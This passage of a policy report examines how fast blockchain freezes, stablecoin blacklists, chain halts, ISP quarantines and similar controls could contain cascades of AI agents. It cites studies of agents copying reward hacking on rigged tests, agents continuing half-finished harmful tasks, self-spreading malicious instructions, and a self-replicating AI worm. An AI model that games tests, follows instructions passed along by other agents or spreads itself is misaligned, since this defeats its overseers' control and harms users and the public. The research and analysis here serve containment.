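If a share *q* of blocks omits a payment, each new block includes it with probability 1 − *q*. On average it takes 1/(1 − *q*) blocks until one does, so on Ethereum

expected wait = 12 / (1 − *q*) seconds

The formula assumes that blocks have room and that the payment offers a high enough fee.

| Share of blocks that omit the payment | Expected wait | Chance of still waiting after five minutes |
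|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds | 0% |
| 80% | 1 minute | 0.4% |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 7% |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 78% |

Persuading the last few unwilling builders and validators therefore adds far more delay than persuading the first ones. If the two largest builders agreed to omit a payment, they would delay it by a minute or two. Raising the share of blocks that omit it from 90% to 99% would add another 18 minutes, but many small participants would have to agree.

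Even a short delay could slow a cascade in which each step must wait for the previous one. Ten such steps would normally take two minutes, but they would take ten if 80% of blocks omitted the agents' payments. The effect is smaller when many agents act at once, because the next unfiltered block can include all their waiting payments. Builders would also need a list of the agents' addresses to know which payments to omit.

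### From delay to exclusion

To keep a payment off the chain permanently, validators also have to reject other validators' blocks that contain it. The result depends on how much of the stake the validators rejecting them hold.

If validators with more than a third of the stake refuse to vote for a chain that contains the payment, the others can't reach the two thirds needed for finality. The payment is still in the chain, and a shop that doesn't insist on finality can send the part. Software faults interrupted finality on Ethereum twice in May 2023, for about 25 minutes and then about an hour, and people could still make payments. If an interruption lasts longer than four rounds, the validators whose votes are missing begin to lose their deposits. Finality can resume once the others hold two thirds of what remains, which can take days or weeks.

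Validators that hold more than half of the stake can exclude the payment entirely. Ethereum's software follows the branch of the chain with the most votes, so the majority can vote for a branch without the payment and abandon any block that contains it. The validator that proposed the abandoned block loses its reward, which gives the remaining validators a reason to exclude the payment too. Users could respond by adopting new software that ignores the majority's deposits, but they would first have to agree on it.

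Validators might also reject each other's blocks for profit. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) models a blockchain that gives each block's whole reward to its proposer, so if a coalition shuts out everyone else, its members earn more. If the coalition holds 60% of the voting power, a member with 3% earns 5% of the rewards. Earlier work had concluded that every validator should join such a coalition. Jiang and colleagues show that large validators can do worse as a group, because the coalition may have enough power to exclude others before all of the large validators have joined, and those left outside earn nothing. The currency's price may also fall if users notice a large coalition.

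That result makes spontaneous exclusion less likely, but it doesn't cover validators obeying a government. A validator facing prosecution would consider the legal risk as well as block rewards.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

The United States tested much of this path in August 2022, when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that pools deposits so that observers can't tell whose money comes out. The Treasury alleged that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Nobody could switch off its main contracts, because their developers had given up the ability to change them.

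Infura and Alchemy quickly blocked access to the contracts through their servers. After Ethereum adopted its current validator system that September, more than 80% of relay-built blocks initially came from relays that had promised to comply with the sanctions.

Transactions involving sanctioned addresses still got through. Heimbach and colleagues examined about 1.4 million blocks up to the end of March 2023 for transfers to or from 134 of these addresses. They found that these transfers were twice as likely to appear in blocks built without relays as in blocks built with them. The relays' own filters also had significant gaps.

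In *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), Wahrstätter and colleagues found that 46% of Ethereum blocks came from participants who intended to comply, and that the affected transactions took 85% longer on average to enter a block. The formula predicts the same increase for *q* = 0.46:

1 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.85

The exact match is partly luck, because the share of compliant blocks changed from month to month, but it supports the main point that filtering by nearly half of the network added only seconds of delay.

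The sanctions had a much larger effect on Tornado Cash's users. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, counted deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains. Users had been making more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week on Ethereum. Within a month of the sanctions, activity had fallen by more than 90% on all three chains. The pools for the largest deposits emptied first. Fewer deposits also made the remaining users easier to trace, which gave them another reason to leave.

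In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction smart contracts that nobody owns or controls, and the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025. Activity on Tornado Cash had not rebounded by that June, when the data end. Some users may have returned later or moved to copies of it under other names, which the data leave out.

Cristodaro and colleagues conclude that legal and reputational signals alone can disable a decentralised tool, but the data can't separate those signals from other events that August. The project's website and code pages went offline, access companies blocked it, and Dutch police arrested one of its developers two days after the announcement. Still, people stopped using contracts that continued to work. The operators of self-hosted agents might respond to a legal threat the same way, but a month is far too long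 to wait for that response during a cascade.

### How Sui's validators froze $162 million

On some blockchains, validators can exclude an address within hours. On 22 May 2025 someone stole about $220 million from Cetus, the largest decentralised exchange on the Sui blockchain, by exploiting a mathematical error in the exchange's contracts.

Cetus's timeline puts the first suspicious transactions at about 10:30 UTC. Staff identified the attack 23 minutes later and had disabled the affected contracts by 11:20. The thief had already begun moving money to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it. About $60 million left this way.

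At about 12:50 the validators began to ignore transactions from the thief's addresses. Haotian, in *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, and other commentators describe a settings file on each Sui validator that lists addresses to refuse. Sui's developers circulated an updated list, and validators loaded it. The commentator 0x_Todd points out that without this feature Cetus would have had to call 113 validators one by one and would have been too late.

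A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, so once validators with just over a third had loaded the list, the thief could not move the remaining $162 million. On Ethereum, validators with the same share of the stake would only have added six seconds to the average wait by refusing the thief's transactions, unless they also withheld their votes from other validators' blocks.

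Recovering the frozen money took a separate software change. Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, proposed letting a chosen recovery transaction skip the signature check, but withdrew the proposal within hours after a backlash, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*. A week after the theft, validators with about 91% of the stake approved a software upgrade that did much the same thing and moved the money to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company.

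### How Arbitrum's council moved 30,766 ETH

Arbitrum is a secondary chain built on Ethereum. Its Security Council has 12 members, and any nine of them can change its core contracts immediately in an emergency.

On 18 April 2026, a thief took tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by staked ether. The thief held 30,766 ETH of the proceeds, worth about $71 million, at an address on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council took that ETH.

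Contributors to the project prepared the transaction, and the council checked and signed it. The council first replaced the inbox contract on Ethereum, which passes messages to Arbitrum, with a version that could send a message that appeared to come from any address. It then used this version to send an order in the thief's name, which transferred the ETH to an address that nobody could spend from without a further decision by Arbitrum's governance. Finally, it restored the original contract. These steps ran as a single operation, so nobody else could use the altered contract in between.

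Arbitrum's council must have acted on the evening of 20 April, two days after the theft. Arbitrum's post gives the time as 11:26 p.m. Eastern on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day. The council recovered about a quarter of the stolen value. It said it had acted with input from law enforcement on the thief's identity.

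Nine people can sign a transaction in less than two days, so most of that time probably went into identifying the thief, designing the operation and deciding whether to carry it out. A council could prepare the operation in advance and act faster next time.

### Objections about neutrality

Many blockchain users want validators to process every valid transaction without judging its purpose, a principle they call credible neutrality. David Rodriguez of Blockworks Advisory called the Sui freeze "a slippery slope". Marc Zeller, who worked on the governance of the lending service Aave, predicted that Aave would never operate on Sui. Haotian asked who decides which money counts as stolen, and who would be next.

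The Sui Foundation replied that neither it nor Mysten Labs can block addresses or control independent validators. This is formally true, because each validator edits its own file. But Blockworks notes that each validator needed a bond of 30 million SUI, then worth about $114 million, which made a strong suggestion from the foundation hard to ignore. According to 0x_Todd, most validators adopt the recommended list automatically.

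Supporters of the freezes ask what the alternative would be. Haotian, though critical, doubts that users under attack would want a chain that does nothing. On Arbitrum's forum, Robby Greenfield contrasted the council with Aave, where changes normally go through a slower vote. Greenfield said that Aave had about $8 billion exposed to a cascade of forced sales after the Kelp theft, and that its governance could not adjust the risk settings in time.

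Greenfield supported the result but objected to how much power the council has. Another commenter praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. Greenfield has the better argument, because a group that can replace core contracts can do nearly anything with them, and only its members' judgement kept this action narrow. Several people asked Arbitrum to publish rules on when the council may act and who may request it.

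Those rules would be harder to write for a cascade of agents. Both freezes responded to a theft with identifiable victims and few addresses. If thousands of agents lawfully buy the same token, there may be no victims until prices collapse, and a council would have to choose whose trades to block. The freeze itself might take minutes, but agreeing on which addresses to freeze could take much longer.

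### Stopping a whole chain

Validators can halt the whole chain instead of choosing which addresses to block. On 6 October 2022 a thief exploited a bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains, and created 2 million BNB, worth about $570 million, on what is now called BNB Smart Chain. The chain had only 26 active validators. Its operators contacted them one by one, and the validators stopped producing blocks a few hours after the theft began. The chain stayed down for about eight hours. BNB Chain estimated that $100 million to $110 million had already left the chain, so the halt trapped most of the money.

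Berachain's validators halted the chain on 3 November 2025 after a flaw in the exchange software Balancer put about $12 million on the chain at risk. Developers prepared an emergency upgrade, and the chain restarted the next day. The person holding the money returned it.

A halt affects every agent that uses the chain, but it also stops everyone else's payments and can lead to new losses. Someone who has borrowed against a deposit may need to add money when the deposit's price falls, or the lending contract will sell it. During a halt the borrower can't add money, while the price keeps moving on other markets. When the chain restarts, the contracts may sell many deposits at once.

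Halting a blockchain is practical mainly when it has few validators or when they all follow one team. Taking away validators' servers is a weaker measure. Solana, for example, kept running after the hosting company Hetzner banned its validators. Solana needs validators holding two thirds of the stake to keep running, so it would have stopped if more than a third of the stake had gone offline.

### One sequencer instead of many validators

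Most large secondary chains have a single sequencer, often run by the company that built the chain. That company can refuse a transaction, or stop ordering transactions altogether, without consulting outsiders. In June 2024, after a theft of about $6.8 million from the exchange Velocore, the Linea chain's team stopped its sequencer for about an hour and blocked the thief's addresses. The team acknowledged that it could do this because Linea still relied on centralised operations, and said it intended to decentralise them.

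Some chains limit how long a sequencer can hold back a transaction. On Arbitrum, users can submit a transaction through Ethereum instead, and after about 24 hours anyone can force the chain to include it. This protects users from lasting censorship, but a cascade could end long before then. A sequencer is therefore one of the few operators in this report that can act within seconds on every agent using its system, much as the exchange did in 2010, though it has no power over what those agents do on other chains.

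### Freezes by stablecoin issuers

The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze an address on every chain where it controls the coin's contract. Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, can both do this by adding the address to a blacklist in the contract. The address still shows its balance, and its owner can still spend other currencies from it, but any attempt to send the frozen coins fails.

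On the day the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. Tether waited for a specific request from the authorities and did not begin freezing all addresses on the US sanctions list until December 2023. The speed of a freeze therefore depends on the issuer's policy as well as its technology.

Tether froze $3.3 billion of USDT at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, according to AMLBot, a company that sells anti-money-laundering tools. Circle froze $109 million at 372 addresses. Tether froze more because it is willing to act on police requests, whereas Circle usually waits for a court order or sanctions.

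After Tether decides to freeze an address, several people have to approve the freeze, and the first approval is visible on the blockchain before the last one takes effect. In one case that AMLBot examined, the gap was about 44 minutes. By May 2025, owners had moved about $78 million out of addresses during such gaps. Issuers could shorten the gap by collecting all the approvals before posting any to the blockchain.

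Freezes by stablecoin issuers may reach more agents than any measure by validators, because stablecoins suit agents that buy goods priced in dollars. For example, x402, a system from the crypto exchange Coinbase that lets software pay for web services, mainly uses the stablecoin USDC. But the issuer still needs to know which addresses to freeze, and some addresses, such as those of exchanges, hold money for many people.

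Both contracts also have a pause function that stops all transfers of the coin on that chain. Pausing would not require a list of addresses and could take effect in the next block, but it would freeze every holder's coins, including those of people with no connection to agents. More than $150 billion of USDT is in circulation. A pause might also make people fear that the coin had failed and rush to sell it on exchanges that were still open.

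In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 will require licensed issuers to be able to freeze or block coins when they receive a lawful order. The act doesn't create a special power for cascades, so officials would need grounds for the order under another law.

### FOCIL, a plan to force inclusion

Ethereum's developers have been designing a change, called Fork-Choice Enforced Inclusion Lists (FOCIL), that would make builders' refusals much less effective. Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues describe the design in *EIP-7805*.

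For each block, Ethereum's software would pick a committee of 16 validators, who would each publish a list of transactions from the waiting pool. The next block's builder would have to include every listed transaction unless the block was full or the transaction was no longer valid. Other validators would vote for the block only if it met this requirement.

One willing committee member would be enough to force a payment in. A developer, rahulbarmann, in *Formalizing FOCIL in Lean 4*, proved this with proof-checking software, on Ethereum's usual assumption that more than two thirds of validators follow the rules. If a share *s* of validators refuses to list the payment, the chance that all 16 members refuse is *s*¹⁶. Counting only payments that enter through the lists,

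expected wait = 12 / (1 − *s*¹⁶) seconds

At 80% the wait is about 12 seconds instead of a minute, and at 99% it is about 81 seconds instead of 20 minutes. FOCIL would not stop a majority of validators from excluding a payment, because they could ignore the lists when they vote. It also would not override a stablecoin freeze, because a payment can enter a block and still fail.

Thiery and Song (2025), in *FOCIL Readiness for Hegotá*, argue that FOCIL would keep competitors from bribing or pressuring a few companies to hold back a transaction. In one of their examples, a borrower could be sure of adding collateral to a loan in time to prevent a forced sale. During a cascade, a filter that omitted transactions to slow agents could block that payment too if it was too broad, and cause more of the forced sales it was meant to prevent.

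Ameen Soleimani, founder of the privacy service Privacy Pools, thinks FOCIL's benefits are overstated. He says in DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade* (2026) that about 90% of validators declined to include Tornado Cash transactions, which still went through because other validators were willing to include them. At that rate, the delay formula gives an average wait of only two minutes. He also warns that FOCIL could expose American validators to prosecution by forcing them to include payments from sanctioned addresses. Supporters reply that Ethereum's rules should guarantee inclusion instead of leaving it to the goodwill of block builders, especially as block building becomes more concentrated.

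FOCIL's schedule has slipped repeatedly. Developers left it out of Glamsterdam, the next major upgrade, to limit new code, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026). They then made it a main feature of the following upgrade, Hegotá. The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026) reported that it was on the foundation's "must-ship" list as late as September.

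On 3 December 2026 the developers agreed to drop FOCIL from Hegotá as well. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Unchained, says that Thiery and Song themselves led the withdrawal. All six teams that write Ethereum's transaction-processing software supported it, citing FOCIL's complexity and a wish to concentrate on signatures that quantum computers can't break. The decision still needs formal approval at a meeting the following week. Hegotá is not due before March 2027, and Basis Desk gives no new date for FOCIL.

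## One cascade tested against every layer

A measure that stops half of the agents in a cascade may only slow it, depending on how many others each agent sets off. Epidemiologists call this number R, and the same arithmetic applies whether the measure is a blocked payment, a suspended server or a power cut.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose each affected agent triggers R others in one interval, such as an hour, and then triggers no more. The number of newly affected agents is multiplied by R each interval.

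A measure with reach *c* keeps that share of the agents from triggering others, which lowers R to R(1 − *c*). The cascade shrinks only if the result is below 1, so the measure needs

*c* > 1 − 1/R

If R is 3 per hour, the measure has to reach more than two thirds of the agents to stop the cascade from growing. Reaching half lowers R to 1.5, so the cascade keeps growing, but its doubling time (ln 2 / ln R hours) rises from about 38 minutes to 1.7 hours. The required reach increases with R, to 90% when R is 10 and 99.9% when R is 1,000.

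Delay matters as much as reach. If R is 2 per hour, a cascade that starts with ten agents affects 640 new ones in the sixth hour, for a total of 1,270. If a measure with a reach of 75% takes effect at that point, R falls to 0.5, and the cascade affects another 640 agents before it dies out, for a total of 1,910. The same measure at the start would have held the total to 20.

Some measures, such as leaving the agents' payments out of most blocks, lengthen the interval without lowering R, so the cascade grows just as large, but more slowly.

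### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes even mixing, meaning any agent is equally likely to trigger any other. Real networks have hubs, such as a popular message site. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) finds that hubs push the threshold for lasting spread towards zero, so a cascade may persist even if the average agent triggers fewer than one other. Hubs also help defenders, because closing one removes far more connections than stopping a few agents at random. Bottlenecks slow a cascade. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues planted a self-spreading idea in one of six coding agents. The idea spread much less when that agent could message only one colleague than when it could message all of them.

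The model also leaves out saturation and assumes there are always more agents to trigger. Slammer, a worm that attacked database servers in January 2003, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected 75,000 machines in under half an hour, according to *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*. At the initial rate, one infected machine would have become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, but growth slowed as the worm ran short of network capacity and new machines to infect. A measure that takes effect during such a slowdown may get credit for a decline in growth that would have happened anyway.

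The model also leaves out adaptation by agents and their operators. Blocked agents may retry or switch to another service, which would raise R wherever the measure doesn't apply. Operators who hear about the cascade may switch their agents off, which would lower R.

Some agents keep triggering others, as a mutual fund's program kept selling in 2010. If every agent keeps triggering three others an hour, a measure that stops two thirds of the newly triggered agents still leaves the number of active agents doubling every hour.

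### Reaction times for Code Red

Computer worms are the best-studied cascades of this kind. In July 2001, Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* estimates that each infected machine could at first infect about 1.8 others per hour, so the worm would take about seven hours to spread widely.

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated two ways of containing such a worm: blocking the address of each infected machine, and recognising the worm's content and blocking it whichever machine sends it. If every network took part, address blocking kept infections below 1% for a day only with a reaction time under 20 minutes. Content filtering achieved the same with a reaction time of up to two hours, because one description of the worm was enough to stop every copy, while the address list needed a new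 entry for each infected machine. Address blocking would also cut off any uninfected machine listed by mistake.

Partial cooperation was much less effective. With filters on the customer networks of three quarters of all autonomous systems, and a two-hour reaction time, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest ISPs kept infections below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But against a worm that searched for victims ten times as fast, even the 100 largest ISPs could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Those ISPs covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm still spread through the rest.

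Freezing wallets or quarantining homes one by one resembles the address list, while correcting a false price at its source is closer to the content filter. Harmful instructions that agents pass to one another would be harder to filter than Code Red, because a language model can reword them each time. Moore and colleagues note that content filtering would work no better than an address list against a worm that changed with every copy.

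### Do agents copy one another?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether bad behaviour spreads between AI agents, using 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions required agents to report faults like this and forbade them to work around the test. Agents that wrote code to pass it anyway were cheating.

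In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents worked honestly. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

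Copying does not explain all of this. Eleven per cent of a network's 191 unplanted agents is about 21, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheating probably had another cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when they saw no earlier work.

The results do not give a value of R for the open internet, because they measure the share of agents that cheated, not how many others each cheater set off. The planted cheater also never stopped, every agent in the networks used the same OpenAI model, and the number of neighbours was fixed. Another model might behave very differently. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. None of the network agents went on to cheat on a second problem.

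R can be written as the number of contacts per agent multiplied by the chance that a contact adopts the behaviour. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to that chance by giving agents the record of a half-finished harmful task and telling them to continue. Four model set-ups carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on ordinary tasks. At those rates, R would reach 1 with about 1 to 2.5 contacts per agent.

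Contacts are hard to count, though. Wu and colleagues found that a common testing tool's default settings let supposedly separate agents exchange data. They say R has to be estimated for each deployment, and that their experiments did not demonstrate a chain of infections. *AgentWorm* (2026) puts R at 2.0 to 4.2 for a self-spreading attack. A measure would need a reach of 50% to 76% to stop it. But these R values are projections that assume five contacts per agent, and halving the contacts would halve R.

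### Panic selling on a blockchain

Suppose thousands of agents hold the same token on a secondary chain. The price drops, some agents sell, and the lower price leads others to sell too. If the chain has a single sequencer, its operator can act first, halting all transactions within seconds of deciding to.

The halt doesn't stop trading in the same token elsewhere. If R is 3 and the halted chain accounts for 60% of the spread, R falls only to 1.2, so selling on other markets continues to grow, and faster if agents move there. The halt also harms everyone with a payment waiting on the chain, especially borrowers who can't add collateral before the contracts sell their deposits.

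Ethereum has no such operator. Its two largest block builders could delay the agents' trades by a minute or two, which would lengthen the interval. A stablecoin issuer could pause its coin, but that might add to the panic.

A measure that takes effect slowly could easily miss the panic. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trading agent and found that herd-following agents caused the most frequent but shortest episodes of market stress. Manipulators caused fewer, longer episodes. The pilot used hourly prices, so it is weak evidence about a crash that lasts ten minutes.

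### Flooding a shared service

Agents can also overwhelm a service by using it as intended. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases of this in 11 jurisdictions, mostly involving language models that produce text cheaply. Chan considers complicated services that offer money the most exposed in the near term.

In the cascade version, a public office opens a grant with limited funds. Agents apply at once, the website slows down, and agents try again when their applications fail. If each failure leads to two more attempts, R is 2, and the office has to keep more than half of the failed attempts from causing retries to bring R below 1.

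The office itself can act first, by putting applicants in a queue, limiting attempts or charging a fee. Measures at the other layers are poorly suited to this case. Suspending the office's domain name would block applicants who could still get through the flood, and the agents could return as soon as the name worked again. An ISP can't tell an applicant from an applicant's agent. A hosting provider could suspend agents on its own servers, but not those running on home computers.

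A queue on the website misses applications sent by email and agents that move on to another office. Fees are quick to introduce, but people with little money lose the most access. Chan expects governments' existing options to stop most floods and recommends that governments prepare now so they don't have to rely on fees.

### Instructions passing between home machines

In the third cascade, an agent on a home computer reads a message with malicious instructions, follows them and sends them on. If the messages pass through one site, its operator can act first by removing them. Removal doesn't stop agents that have already read the instructions, or those that email each other directly.

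Without a shared site, ISPs or antivirus companies would have to find the machines. In the Mirai trial, the ISP received reports on only about a tenth of the infected customers that researchers detected. Reaching 10% of the machines would lower R from 2 to 1.8, and wrongly flagged households would lose their connections for very little benefit.

A worm that carries its own model is a harder case. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. It ran an open-weight model on the graphics chips of machines it had taken over. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of about 20 machines, or 62% of the network. That is just over four doublings in a week, or one every 38 hours. An ISP could quarantine infected machines at that pace if it could recognise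 them. But the test network was small, so the worm may have spread faster than this average before it ran short of targets.

The worm had no central server whose removal would stop it. Anthropic's researchers warned in October that small models may be only "months away" from copying themselves between smart devices, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more sceptical, because moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored network would attract attention. That objection is good for the largest models but weaker for Guan and colleagues' worm, whose model fits on a single graphics chip. It doesn't apply to instructions, which are only text.

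A warning is the gentlest measure against this cascade. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune to self-spreading ideas. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. But timing matters. In another of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 82% if the shared record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. An agent's developer could include a warning before any cascade begins, and a false alarm would do almost no harm to bystanders.

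### The layers side by side

Entries marked "est." are rough judgements or come from worked examples with assumed figures. The others reflect recorded cases, technical limits or existing rules.

| Measure | Delay | Reach | Selectivity | Bystander cost | Who can order it | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISP quarantines homes | Minutes with a list ready (est.); up to a day or more with daily reports | Low (est.) | Poor: about 9% of flagged homes correct (est.) | Household offline, perhaps without emergency calls | ISP, court or regulator | Within minutes (est.) |
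| Government shuts down the internet | Minutes to hours if prepared | Most agents in the country, few abroad (est.) | Very poor | About $1.6 million an hour in Iran (est.) | Government | Within hours, but the cascade may restart (est.) |
| Registry suspends a shared domain name | A minute to two days | Agents that rely on the name | Depends on who else uses it | Other users lose the service | Registry, registrar or court | With the same lag |
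| Host suspends servers | Seconds to minutes after a decision | Agents at that host | Good if the host can identify them (est.) | Wrongly suspended customers | Host or court | Within minutes (est.) |
| Government stops chip sales | Months to years | Under 2% of graphics cards after a month (est.) | None | Everyone who needs a new chip | Government | Slowly (est.) |
| System maker blocks a program | Minutes to a day (est.) | That maker's systems; rarely Linux | Good only if the agent is recognisable | Very little, up to billions of dollars for a faulty update | System maker | Easily, unless machines crash |
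| Utility cuts power to a district | Minutes | Machines there without batteries | None | About $250 per home for six hours (est.) | Grid operator, in a grid emergency | Minutes to hours (est.) |
| Utility disconnects a data centre | Up to 30 minutes under the Texas order | The whole site, once backup power runs out | None within the site | All its other customers | Grid operator, in a grid emergency | Within hours (est.) |
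| Issuer freezes stablecoins | About 44 minutes after the first approval in one case | Coins at listed addresses | Good with an accurate list | Wrongly listed owners | Issuer, court or authorities | Easily (est.) |
| Operators halt a blockchain | Seconds with one sequencer (est.); hours on BNB Smart Chain | All agents on that chain | None | All its users, with forced sales afterwards | Sequencer's operator or validators | Within hours |

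### What it costs to have the controls

A government that builds controls to stop cascades can also use them for other purposes. Iran's filters can cut off protesters as easily as they can cut off software. Even in countries with independent courts, officials may use a fast procedure designed for cascades on slower, less serious problems simply because it is available.

The controls also attract attackers, as critics of remote electricity switches and chip kill switches warn. More automation helps a control keep up with a cascade, but it leaves fewer people in a position to notice a forged command.

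Defenders may also lose services they need. The domain name that stopped WannaCry worked only on copies that could reach it. Shutting down the internet that afternoon would have slowed the spread between networks, but copies already running would have gone on to encrypt files.

False alarms are likely too. Walker (2026) reported in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that in November 2026, in quick succession, Americans were locked out of bank accounts, kept from boarding flights and unable to check their email. Those outages were probably unconnected, but an official watching for a cascade could have mistaken them for one and shut down services that still worked.

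### The case for narrow powers prepared in advance

Arbitrum's council probably spent most of the two days before it acted deciding what to do, whereas Uganda's mobile operators had an order that set a time, and they met it. If a cascade doubles every hour, acting three hours sooner because the rules were already settled would leave it an eighth of the size it would otherwise have reached.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage before its accidental off switch halted it after seven hours. They put the damage from NotPetya, another 2017 worm, at about $10 billion, and think worst-case versions of the two could have cost around $100 billion. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for worms that destroy data, so they are a poor guide to a cascade of shopping agents. The experts they surveyed disagreed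 about how much safeguards on AI models would reduce the risk, which is a reason to have a way to contain cascades as well.

A narrow power would specify the service it covers, the event that triggers it and when it lapses. The 2010 trading pause had all three limits. For slower measures, the rules could also exempt essential services, require several people to approve an order, and make the order public afterwards. These limits work only if they are enforced. India still orders a great many internet shutdowns despite having similar rules.

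Someone also has to pay for the preparation. *Internet Quarantines* (2010) describes a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft to treat infected computers as a public-health problem, with ISPs isolating them, then cleaning and updating them. Nine years later, few ISPs had the quarantine networks this would need.

### Identities instead of bans

Dean Ball, who proposed lasting identifiers for agents, thinks governments will be tempted to ban agents without owners, and that a ban would mostly be a mistake. It would shut harmless agents out of lawful work and push them towards crime, much as Ball thinks the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. With identifiers, authorities could freeze the assets of agents known for crime, and other agents would have a reason to behave. Ball would still restrict what ownerless agents can do in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

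Identifiers could make several of the measures in the table more selective, because a host or a stablecoin issuer would know which customers were agents. They could also extend a measure's reach. If R is 3 and 70% of the spread passes through services that check identifiers, the cascade would just begin to shrink if those services refused the listed agents, provided the agents didn't go elsewhere.

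But Ball's scheme is meant for agents that commit crimes, and most agents in a cascade may have done nothing wrong. Blacklisting them would be unfair and might outlast the emergency. The system would need a separate way to pause an agent for an hour without marking it as a criminal. Ball also considers tying identifiers to a model family, so that serious crimes by some copies could exclude every ownerless copy of the same model. That would exclude many agents at once, including those that had behaved well.

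Nobody has built the system, and Ball is unsure who could. Americans distrust federal identity schemes, and Ball doubts that the US government is competent to lead the work. A startup or nonprofit might do better, but it would need the public's trust and help from the government.
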